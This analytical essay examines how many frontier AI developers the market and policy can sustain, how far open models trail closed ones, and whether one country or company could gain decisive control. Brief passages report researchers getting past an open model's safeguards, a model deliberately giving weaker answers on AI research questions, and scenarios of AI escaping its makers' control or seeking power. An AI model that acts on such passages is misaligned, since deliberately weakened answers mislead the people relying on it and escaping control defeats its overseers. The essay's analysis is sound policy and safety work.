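Supporters of openness reply that defences would spread too. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to find its weak points. Fuzzers have long been better at this than any unaided human, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders, who can test their own systems more thoroughly than an attacker can. The reply is convincing for a software company that can find and fix a flaw the same day, but a hospital with old equipment and no security staff may take months. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker does not have to wait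 for an organisation to adopt a new tool.

Competition can also reward safety. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers at once. The harm done by a social media feed is hard to show, and companies competing for attention have neglected safety. AI has both kinds of product. A company whose AI agent deletes customers' files will lose those customers. But if a stranger uses the company's model to help make a weapon, the victims aren't its customers, and if the stranger used a modified open model, investigators might never learn which model it was. Without regulation, competition will do little to prevent that kind of harm.

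The last reply is that concentrated power is itself a catastrophic risk, as Hadshar and Davidson also argued about a single Western project. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an organisation with supreme power would attract ruthless people who wanted to run it, and that rival states might attack before it could take over. In the example with independent errors, five developers had a 10% chance of disaster between them. A single project would be safer only if the combined risk of it causing an accident, being used to seize power or being attacked by a rival were below 10%. With twenty developers, that threshold would be more than three times as high. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust any such calculation, because forecasters' estimates of AI risk often differ by a factor of ten or more and nobody has a sound basis for choosing between them.

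## How many developers there will be

Whether the world has five AGI developers or twenty depends largely on money. A company must spend enormous sums to stay at the frontier, and can do so only while customers or backers pay for it. Others can follow more cheaply because algorithms improve and they can copy from existing models. Governments and the leading companies are trying to slow some of these followers.

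### How many companies the market can support

Suppose customers spend $300 billion a year on frontier AI, the companies selling it share that revenue equally, and staying at the frontier costs each of them $100 billion a year. A single company would make a profit of $200 billion, which would attract a second. Two companies would each take in $150 billion and make a profit of $50 billion. Three would each take in $100 billion and just cover their costs. A fourth would cut each company's revenue to $75 billion, and all four would lose money until one gave up, so this market has room for three.

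The number of developers depends on the ratio of revenue to cost. If the cost of staying at the frontier rose tenfold to $1 trillion, and revenue rose tenfold too, there would still be room for three. Costs would have to grow faster than revenue to leave only one project, so the rising cost of training, which people who expect a single AGI project often cite, is not enough on its own. Hadshar and Davidson make this argument in an appendix to their Forethought note on a single Western project. They accept that economies of scale favour fewer projects, but a second project has a reason to enter whenever revenue is more than double the cost.

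Price competition reduces the number of developers. In the example, the companies shared a fixed $300 billion, but real competitors would cut their prices to win customers. The table shows what might happen if each new company reduced the total.

| Companies | Revenue each, if the total stays at $300 billion | Total revenue after price cuts | Revenue each after price cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion |
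| 2 | $150 billion | $260 billion | $130 billion |
| 3 | $100 billion | $210 billion | $70 billion |
| 4 | $75 billion | $160 billion | $40 billion |

The market now has room for only two developers. If their models were identical, prices could fall to the cost of running them, leaving no money for research and training, and only one company could survive. The market can therefore support more developers when their products differ. Lower prices may also attract enough new customers to raise total revenue, in which case the number of developers could grow.

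Price competition was already strong in October 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its price as $2 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $10 per million output tokens. That was half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, yet many customers could get nearly the same ability from Kimi, which scored 55 points to Opus 5.5's 58 in tests by the company Artificial Analysis.

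But companies also learn from each other's published research and hire each other's staff, which can make room for more developers. If that cut the cost of staying at the frontier from $100 billion to $75 billion, the original market could support four companies. Hadshar and Davidson concede that a single project might still be most efficient, since three companies spend $300 billion on work that one might do for $100 billion. But markets do not always produce the cheapest arrangement, and competition may lead to enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending.

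American antitrust authorities can also challenge a merger that would substantially reduce competition, so the three companies could not simply combine to save money. However, the law cannot make a company keep operating at a loss, and it sometimes lets a competitor buy a business that would otherwise fail. Antitrust law could therefore help prevent the three companies from merging into one, but it would not bring new developers into the market.

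Some developers can ignore this arithmetic for years. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their other businesses, a government may support a national champion, and investors may cover losses in hope of later profits. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) links to its own report of stagnant revenue at OpenAI and a forecast that the company would burn $45 billion in cash. Outside money can keep more developers in business than customers would support, but the number could fall quickly if the backers stopped paying.

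### What the frontier costs in 2026

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which gives a rough idea of the real cost. Five developers each spending that much would need about $250 billion a year from customers, parent companies or investors before paying any staff.

Developers also have to buy more chips each year to keep their share. The amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A developer that bought the same amount each year would see its share of the new chips fall by 60% in a year. About 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

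In 2024, Belfield predicted that a frontier training run would soon cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, which would keep nearly everyone out. By 2030, a run might use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4, in a data centre with tens of millions of H100 equivalents. Belfield argued that no university, open-source group or start-up could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars needed, so governments could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. Belfield also listed developments that would undermine the forecast, including much better algorithms and ways to train a model across many separate sites.

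Algorithms have improved a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

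A training run of 10²⁶ operations is surprisingly cheap, at about $110 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. An H100 working at half its peak speed, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take about 56 million H100-hours. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the cost. Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI put at 1.19 million H100 equivalents, could in principle complete the run in two days.

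The largest models probably cost more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov considers 3 × 10²⁶ possible for Claude Fable 5 and guesses about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a bigger model that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. At the same rent, those runs would cost about $330 million and $1.7 billion. Even the larger amount is about 3% of OpenAI's computing budget for one year.

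The rest of a frontier developer's computing goes to experiments, failed runs, further training and answering customers' requests. A start-up might be able to afford the final training run of a frontier model if it already knew exactly how to do it, but finding out how takes thousands of experiments. Anything that reveals the method to outsiders can therefore increase the number of developers.

It also affects who counts as a frontier developer in law. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold could miss some capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, although McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.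 Readers of backslashN's post made a similar point about treaties that limit computing power, arguing that a secret project would need fewer chips than the planners had assumed.

By late 2026 the field was about as large as Belfield had predicted. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general ability in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi outscored GPT-6 Astra on a different index, along with models from Meta, DeepSeek and the electronics maker Xiaomi. With Z.ai, that makes about eight developers at or near the frontier. Moonshot is a start-up, so the cost of reaching the frontier has not yet kept out every start-up.

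### Better algorithms and cheaper followers

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $110 million to train today would cost about $18 million in a year and $3 million in two. Many more organisations could then afford to match today's best models.

Better algorithms would not make it easier to match next year's best models, because the leading developers use them too. The number of developers at the frontier could therefore stay small while the number able to build any particular kind of AI grew rapidly. If AGI is a fixed level of ability, other companies will reach it after the first one does unless something stops them, so the number of AGI developers will depend on the date.

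Suppose a follower immediately learns every improvement in algorithms but has only a third of the leader's computing power for a training run. At sixfold a year, it could match the leader's present model in about seven months. With a tenth of the computing power, it would need about 15 months.

Small developers may take longer than that. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as training runs get bigger. One example is the "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. In Davidson's made-up illustration, it makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A small developer that copied the design would gain little from it, and could not easily learn from tests on small models how much it helps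 larger runs.

Post-training gives followers a cheaper way to improve. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training. On Anthropic's own index of ability they scored 130, 133 and 140, so post-training probably accounted for most of the difference. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pre-training but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149. The evaluation settings varied, so the exact differences mean little, but improvements this large show that a developer does not need to train a bigger model from scratch for every improvement.

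Moonshot's latest release followed this pattern. Franzen describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The company rose from behind several competitors to near the top in about three months without announcing a larger base model.

### Copying through distillation and open weights

Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's results without repeating all its experiments. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the best answers. If the leader's model shows its reasoning, the follower can also train on the steps that led to each answer. This skips much of the trial and error that the leader's model went through to learn to solve the problems.

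A million answers of 5,000 tokens each from Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $100,000, at the price of $20 per million output tokens implied by Willison's comparison. That is less than a thousandth of the cost of the $110 million training run. The follower still needs a capable base model, good questions, and chips to train on the answers. It also has to wait for someone else to build the stronger model, so distillation can help a company stay close to the leader but will rarely put it ahead.

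A newcomer can download an open-weight base model and pay only for post-training, as companies that adapt Chinese models already do. Even more people can run strong models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier AI within a year.

Cybersecurity shows how quickly this can matter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Five months later, Anthropic's researchers found similar strengths in Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The delay had some value, since Anthropic's partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in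 important software. But Bogaart and colleagues describe how Epoch AI's researchers then used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

It is less clear that developers will keep releasing open models. Other companies can host an open model for less, so its developer may struggle to recover the cost of training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) concludes that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It predicts that they will win more of the market for repetitive tasks, but suggests that companies with closed models could gain an advantage by training continually on user feedback. If open developers cannot earn enough to pay for new base models, newcomers will have no recent open model to build on.

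### How far behind the open models are

The delay between the best closed model and an equally good open one is the most direct measure of how fast frontier ability spreads. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

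Other researchers find longer delays. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made the same kind of comparison using Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks, separating those with public questions from those with secret ones.

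| Test | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 | Barry |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

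Part of the difference comes from which tests are used. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and they have good reason to focus on the benchmarks that customers look at. Few developers are likely to have prepared a model for questions about assembling IKEA furniture, and on those questions the gap was about seven months. The three-month figure probably understates how far open models trail on unfamiliar work.

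The length of the gap also depends on the end date used. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. It released the weights on 4 November, when the gap was 64 days, and by Raschka's count in December the gap was 93 days. All three figures are correct, because the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. A measurement taken soon after a release will therefore always show a shorter gap than one taken just before the next release.

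Benchmarks also distinguish models less well as scores approach the maximum. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, therefore compares models on tests that were current in their time. On one such set, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on the same scale and GPT-4o scored 95.5, both too close to the maximum for the test to show much difference between them.

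For the same reason, researchers disagree about the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was widest in December 2024, at nearly ten months, and had shrunk to two to three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest only a month later, in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Raschka's figures show no steady trend either. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days.

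The evidence that the gap has narrowed is somewhat better for hacking, because AISI has used its own tests throughout. It measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, finds that the gap has stayed roughly the same since. Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither could complete the hardest one.

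Extending a trend line is risky with data like these. In *Prediction*, Dborin used Artificial Analysis's scores to estimate that an open model would catch up with the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind on that day.

The difference in ability can also grow while the delay stays constant. If a skill doubles every year, a model three months behind has about 84% as much of it as the leader. If the skill doubles every three months, that model has only half as much. AI that speeds up AI research could therefore increase the leaders' advantage even if open models stayed the same number of months behind. The leading companies also have private models that none of these comparisons include, so open models may be further behind than they appear.

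### Government limits on chips

The United States tries to reduce the number of capable foreign developers through export controls on chips. These controls originally covered only shipments, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a data centre in another country. The Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule in November to cover such rentals too (BIS 2026).

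The rule took effect on 19 November. As the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that a data centre will use to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese developer therefore could not avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt from this second requirement, but the shipments must be reported.

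Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). If each major model came out two months behind the frontier, the gap would grow to eight months before the next one with six months between releases, and to 14 months with a year between them. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would make up part of the difference.

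The rule will probably slow Chinese developers rather than stop them. About 50,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in under seven weeks, and a country that has received 10% of the world's AI computing power has far more than that. The shortage would most affect the experiments Chinese companies run before training a model and the service they can offer customers afterwards. If they have to experiment less, they may rely more on distillation and published research.

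In the longer term, the controls could add developers. Chinese chip makers gain customers who can no longer buy or rent American chips. Restrictions on models have a similar effect. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the AI teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the June order against Anthropic gave other countries a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or buy from less restrictive suppliers.

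Dividing the world market between countries would not by itself make room for more developers. In the opening example, a $300 billion market supported three developers that each cost $100 billion. If politics split that market into $180 billion for American companies and $120 billion for Chinese ones, each part would support only one developer. But neither country's developers could then drive out the other's, so economic pressure alone would not leave the world with a single developer. Either government could also pay for additional developers if it did not want to depend on one.

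### Company limits on rivals

Leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google try to keep competitors behind by forbidding customers to use their services to build competing models. These terms work best against established companies with a lot to lose in a lawsuit. A foreign developer can buy access through an intermediary, and it is hard to prove which answers a developer used in training. In practice, the main penalty is that the provider closes the account.

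Companies therefore also try to make distillation harder. They can check customers' identities, refuse service in some countries, and look for groups of accounts that send unusually large or systematic sets of questions. They can also hide the material that would be most useful for training another model. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, partly to protect its competitive advantage. An outsider could still copy the answers, but would learn less about how the model reached them.

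None of these measures can rule out distillation completely while a company sells its model, because customers have to see the answers. A follower can spread its questions over many accounts so that each looks ordinary. Stricter limits would annoy honest customers, some of whom send millions of similar requests for legitimate reasons.

Anthropic tried another kind of limit with Claude Fable 5. At its release on 9 June 2026, the model gave deliberately weaker answers to questions about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, which calls the measure controversial. Unlike a contract term, the measure reduces the help a competitor gets even if nobody detects the competitor. A weakened answer can also be harder to recognise than a refusal, so a researcher might waste time on bad advice.

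Such a limit would do little to stop Google or OpenAI, which have strong models of their own. It would matter more to start-ups, universities and independent safety researchers who depend on a public product. Anthropic's staff can use the company's best models without the restriction. If AI becomes essential to AI research, a company could sell its models for every other purpose and still keep the advantage that matters most for building the next one. A start-up could switch to a competitor's model or an open one, if one is good enough.

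Secrecy is the oldest of these limits. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Developers usually keep their training compute secret too, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures would hurt the company competitively.

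These limits are hard to judge because the same act can serve safety or profit. Keeping a training method secret may delay a reckless developer, but it also protects the company's income and leaves outsiders with less evidence about the danger. METR could at least publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. Outsiders have no similar chance to check whether a contract term or a weakened answer is needed.

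### Signs of a narrower or wider field

Several developments over the next year or two would show which forces are winning.

| What to watch | Sign of a narrower field | Sign of a wider field |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | A frontier developer sells itself or stops training large models | A newcomer trains a frontier model and covers its costs from customers |
| Chips | The largest developers take a growing share of new capacity | Smaller developers can rent enough for large experiments |
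| Private benchmarks | Open models fall further behind over several releases | New open models match closed ones within weeks |
| Chinese releases | A year or more passes between Moonshot's major models | Moonshot keeps to its present pace despite the chip rule |
| Access to the best models | Companies keep them for their own research | Companies sell them to everyone, including other AI developers |

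No single release or bankruptcy would settle the question, because an excellent open model might have benefited from unusually good timing and a bankruptcy might reflect poor management. The ratio of revenue to cost across several companies would be more informative, but Google and Meta do not publish separate accounts for their AI laboratories. Outsiders may not learn that a developer can no longer afford to build frontier models until it stops releasing competitive ones.

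The restrictions on distillation could test how much open developers depend on copying. If they depend mainly on it, their progress should slow within a release or two after the leading companies block it. If they stay the same distance behind on new, private benchmarks, they must be able to do much of the research themselves, and a closed company could not keep them behind simply by guarding its models' answers. However, the chip rule took effect during the same crackdown, so a slowdown at Moonshot alone would not show which restriction caused it. Developers outside China that lose access to the leading models' answers but can still rent Nvidia chips would make a better comparison.

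## Whether one country or company could gain decisive control

Rivals have usually caught up with the leading AI models within months. Some people expect this to end once AI does most AI research, because the developer in front would then pull away for good. That developer might gain what Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined this as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

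Decisive control requires much more than being the richest or best-armed country. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and still did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. If AI gives its owner a large advantage but not a decisive one, other countries can stay independent and may catch up later. Coming second would then be much less frightening, so there would be less reason to race.

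### Four steps to domination

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of superintelligence will gain such an advantage. They reconstruct it from the writings of people such as Aschenbrenner, who thought "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The argument has four steps:

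1. AI does most of the work of AI research, so human experts no longer limit the pace.
2. The leading developer's small lead grows into a very large one.
3. The leader turns its better AI into military or economic power that nobody can resist.
4. Rivals fail to copy the AI, steal it or attack the project in time.

If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. So people who disagree moderately about each step can reach very different conclusions about the overall probability.

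### AI that does AI research

The first step, AI speeding up AI research, is under way. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying this effect at Anthropic, using internal test results, data on computing use and staff numbers, and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations.

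Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, overall progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

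Cotra also calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. For example, suppose progress that used to take a year now takes six months. The better AI that results makes the same amount of progress in three months, and its successor does so in six weeks. However many steps follow, the total never exceeds 12 months. But research tends to get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. If each step needed twice as much research as the last, the doubling in speed would only offset the extra work, and every step would take six months.

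METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Epoch AI finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI is weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing a research direction takes similar judgment. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, research could go at most five times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly.

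### How a lead grows

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

The ratio of time horizons is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lead gives a ratio of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. The table also shows what would happen if progress were faster.

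| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's estimate) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.8 months | 1.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 102 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

If time horizons double at a steady rate, the leader's relative lead stays constant. At METR's rate, a rival that stays three months behind always has a time horizon 56% as long as the leader's. The relative lead grows only if progress speeds up or the rival falls further behind.

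Suppose one company starts three months after another, and both follow the accelerating path in the earlier example, in which each year's worth of progress takes half as long as the last. At first the follower lacks three months' worth of progress. A little more than 11 months after the leader starts, the leader has made four years' worth and the follower 1.75 years' worth. At METR's doubling time, the difference is a factor of about 180. But the follower will still reach the leader's current level in three months.

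So even an intelligence explosion would not by itself make a lead permanent. The leader would have to use those three months to stop the follower, or to gain something the follower could not match, such as most of the world's new chips. In a presentation to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This has not happened yet, since the best open model was only about three months behind in December 2026.

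### Task length and power

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is fairly reliable, but its estimates of the horizons are less so. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so a developer with a 12-month lead would have a time horizon about 8 to 13 times as long as its rival's. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

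The tasks may also be easier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, forecasts based on METR's measure gave task lengths 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found. If AI is much less useful inside the companies than benchmarks suggest, automating their research will take longer.

Task length, even if measured perfectly, is a poor measure of power. A country whose AI can work on its own for 1.8 times as long does not have 1.8 times as many drones or an army 1.8 times as strong. The extra ability might make no military difference, or it might be just enough to break into an enemy's communications. The table can show how quickly a technical lead might grow, but not when it would become decisive.

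### From better AI to military power

Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence to produce large drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to make nuclear weapons useless. They also expect AI to run factories that can mass-produce such systems.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The improvement must be sudden, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and it must overcome nuclear deterrence. The second condition is very demanding, because even a defense that stopped 98% of 200 nuclear warheads would let four through. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but is not willing to risk losing even one major city.

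Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single improvement in AI would be enough to give one country decisive control. A country with AI at capability level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics could delay their manufacture. A sudden advantage seems most plausible in cyberattacks, because an AI that found a way into an enemy's command systems could use it without waiting for anything to be manufactured.

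Economic dominance would take longer. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and AI lets one grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%. The first would be only 26% richer after one year, but about ten times as rich after ten years. Its wealth could eventually pay for an unbeatable army, but the other country would have years to copy the AI.

### Copying and theft

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the argument that governments should give up safety rules to win the AI race. The argument depends on a lead gained this way lasting, and Abiri finds that leads have not lasted. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted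 nearly 12 times as much private investment in 2024.

Abiri attributes this to falling costs, open publication and researchers who change employers. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. A country that abandons safety rules would therefore accept lasting risks for a temporary benefit. Abiri also doubts that safety rules slow developers much, but one of Abiri's examples weakens that claim. Chinese regulators delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, which is longer than many of the leads in question.

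This evidence comes from a period when companies sold their best models and people did nearly all the research. A developer with an automated research department could keep its best model to itself, which would stop rivals from distilling it. It would also need fewer researchers, who might take its methods to a competitor. Past leads are therefore good evidence that today's leads will not last, but weaker evidence about what would happen after AI took over the research.

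Theft would be harder for the leader to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on the five-level security scale described earlier, and expect reaching the top levels to take much more than a few months. A state that stole the weights of the leader's model would have the model immediately, though it would still need chips and skilled staff to use and improve it. AI might strengthen the leader's defences, but it would also help others steal the weights.

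### How a race could defeat its own purpose

A country that could not copy or steal the AI might attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring domination should expect this, because an enemy with the same belief would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might destroy data centres or chip factories in a limited strike and hope to avoid nuclear war. The leader could escape this danger in three cases:

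- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they have no reason to race either.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely given its size.
- The rivals think they can win, which means that the race is close and the leader may lose.

Even if nobody attacks, two other dangers remain. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and the very fast progress needed for a decisive lead would leave them little time to make it safe. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have great power over other countries and over their own, where democracy could end as a result.

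Whether countries choose to race or show restraint depends on how they value these outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that make racing the best choice whatever the rival does, then adjust them for the dangers of a race and the difficulty of gaining a decisive lead. The numbers in the table only rank the outcomes. The bottom row is an example of what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer restraint if they can rely on each other.

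| View of the race | Neither races | A country races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive lead | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the third row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on those numbers a country never does worse by racing, and it does better by racing if its rival races. So their conclusion also depends on their claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

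In the trust dilemma, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint because it risks war or losing control of the AI. With the numbers in the bottom row, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to race. Inspections could lower that estimate enough for the country to hold back. They would not help much with a government that was sure it could win safely, since its payoffs would still be those in the top row.

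### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to prevent a race. They call this "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one country tried to build superintelligence, others would secretly sabotage the project, then attack it openly with cyberweapons, and bomb its data centres as a last resort. Every country would expect this, so none would try.

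Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might buy time for safety research or an agreement, but doubt the arrangement would last. Better algorithms and chips would let developers do more with smaller, scattered data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. If companies learned to defend against sabotage and hacking, governments could stop them only with missiles. A government might then bomb a data centre because it mistakenly believed its rival was close to superintelligence. Countries might also train their AI to fight and outwit rivals, which could make the AI more likely to seek power for itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer readers to Abecassis, Rehman and colleagues, and Wildeford and Delaney for more reasons why MAIM may be unstable.

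Detection may be the most serious problem. Nuclear deterrence works partly because countries can see a missile launch. A training run that lasted only a few days might end before spies noticed it, and it would look much like ordinary commercial work. To make a threat of bombing credible, countries would need some of the same monitoring as for a treaty, and with that monitoring they could try for an agreement that did not depend on bombing.

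### Why a company is weaker than a state

A company has no army or police, and it depends on outsiders for money, chips and legal protection. Those outsiders can also influence who runs it. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft's support helped him return. A government has even more power over a company, as the United States showed with its June order against Anthropic.

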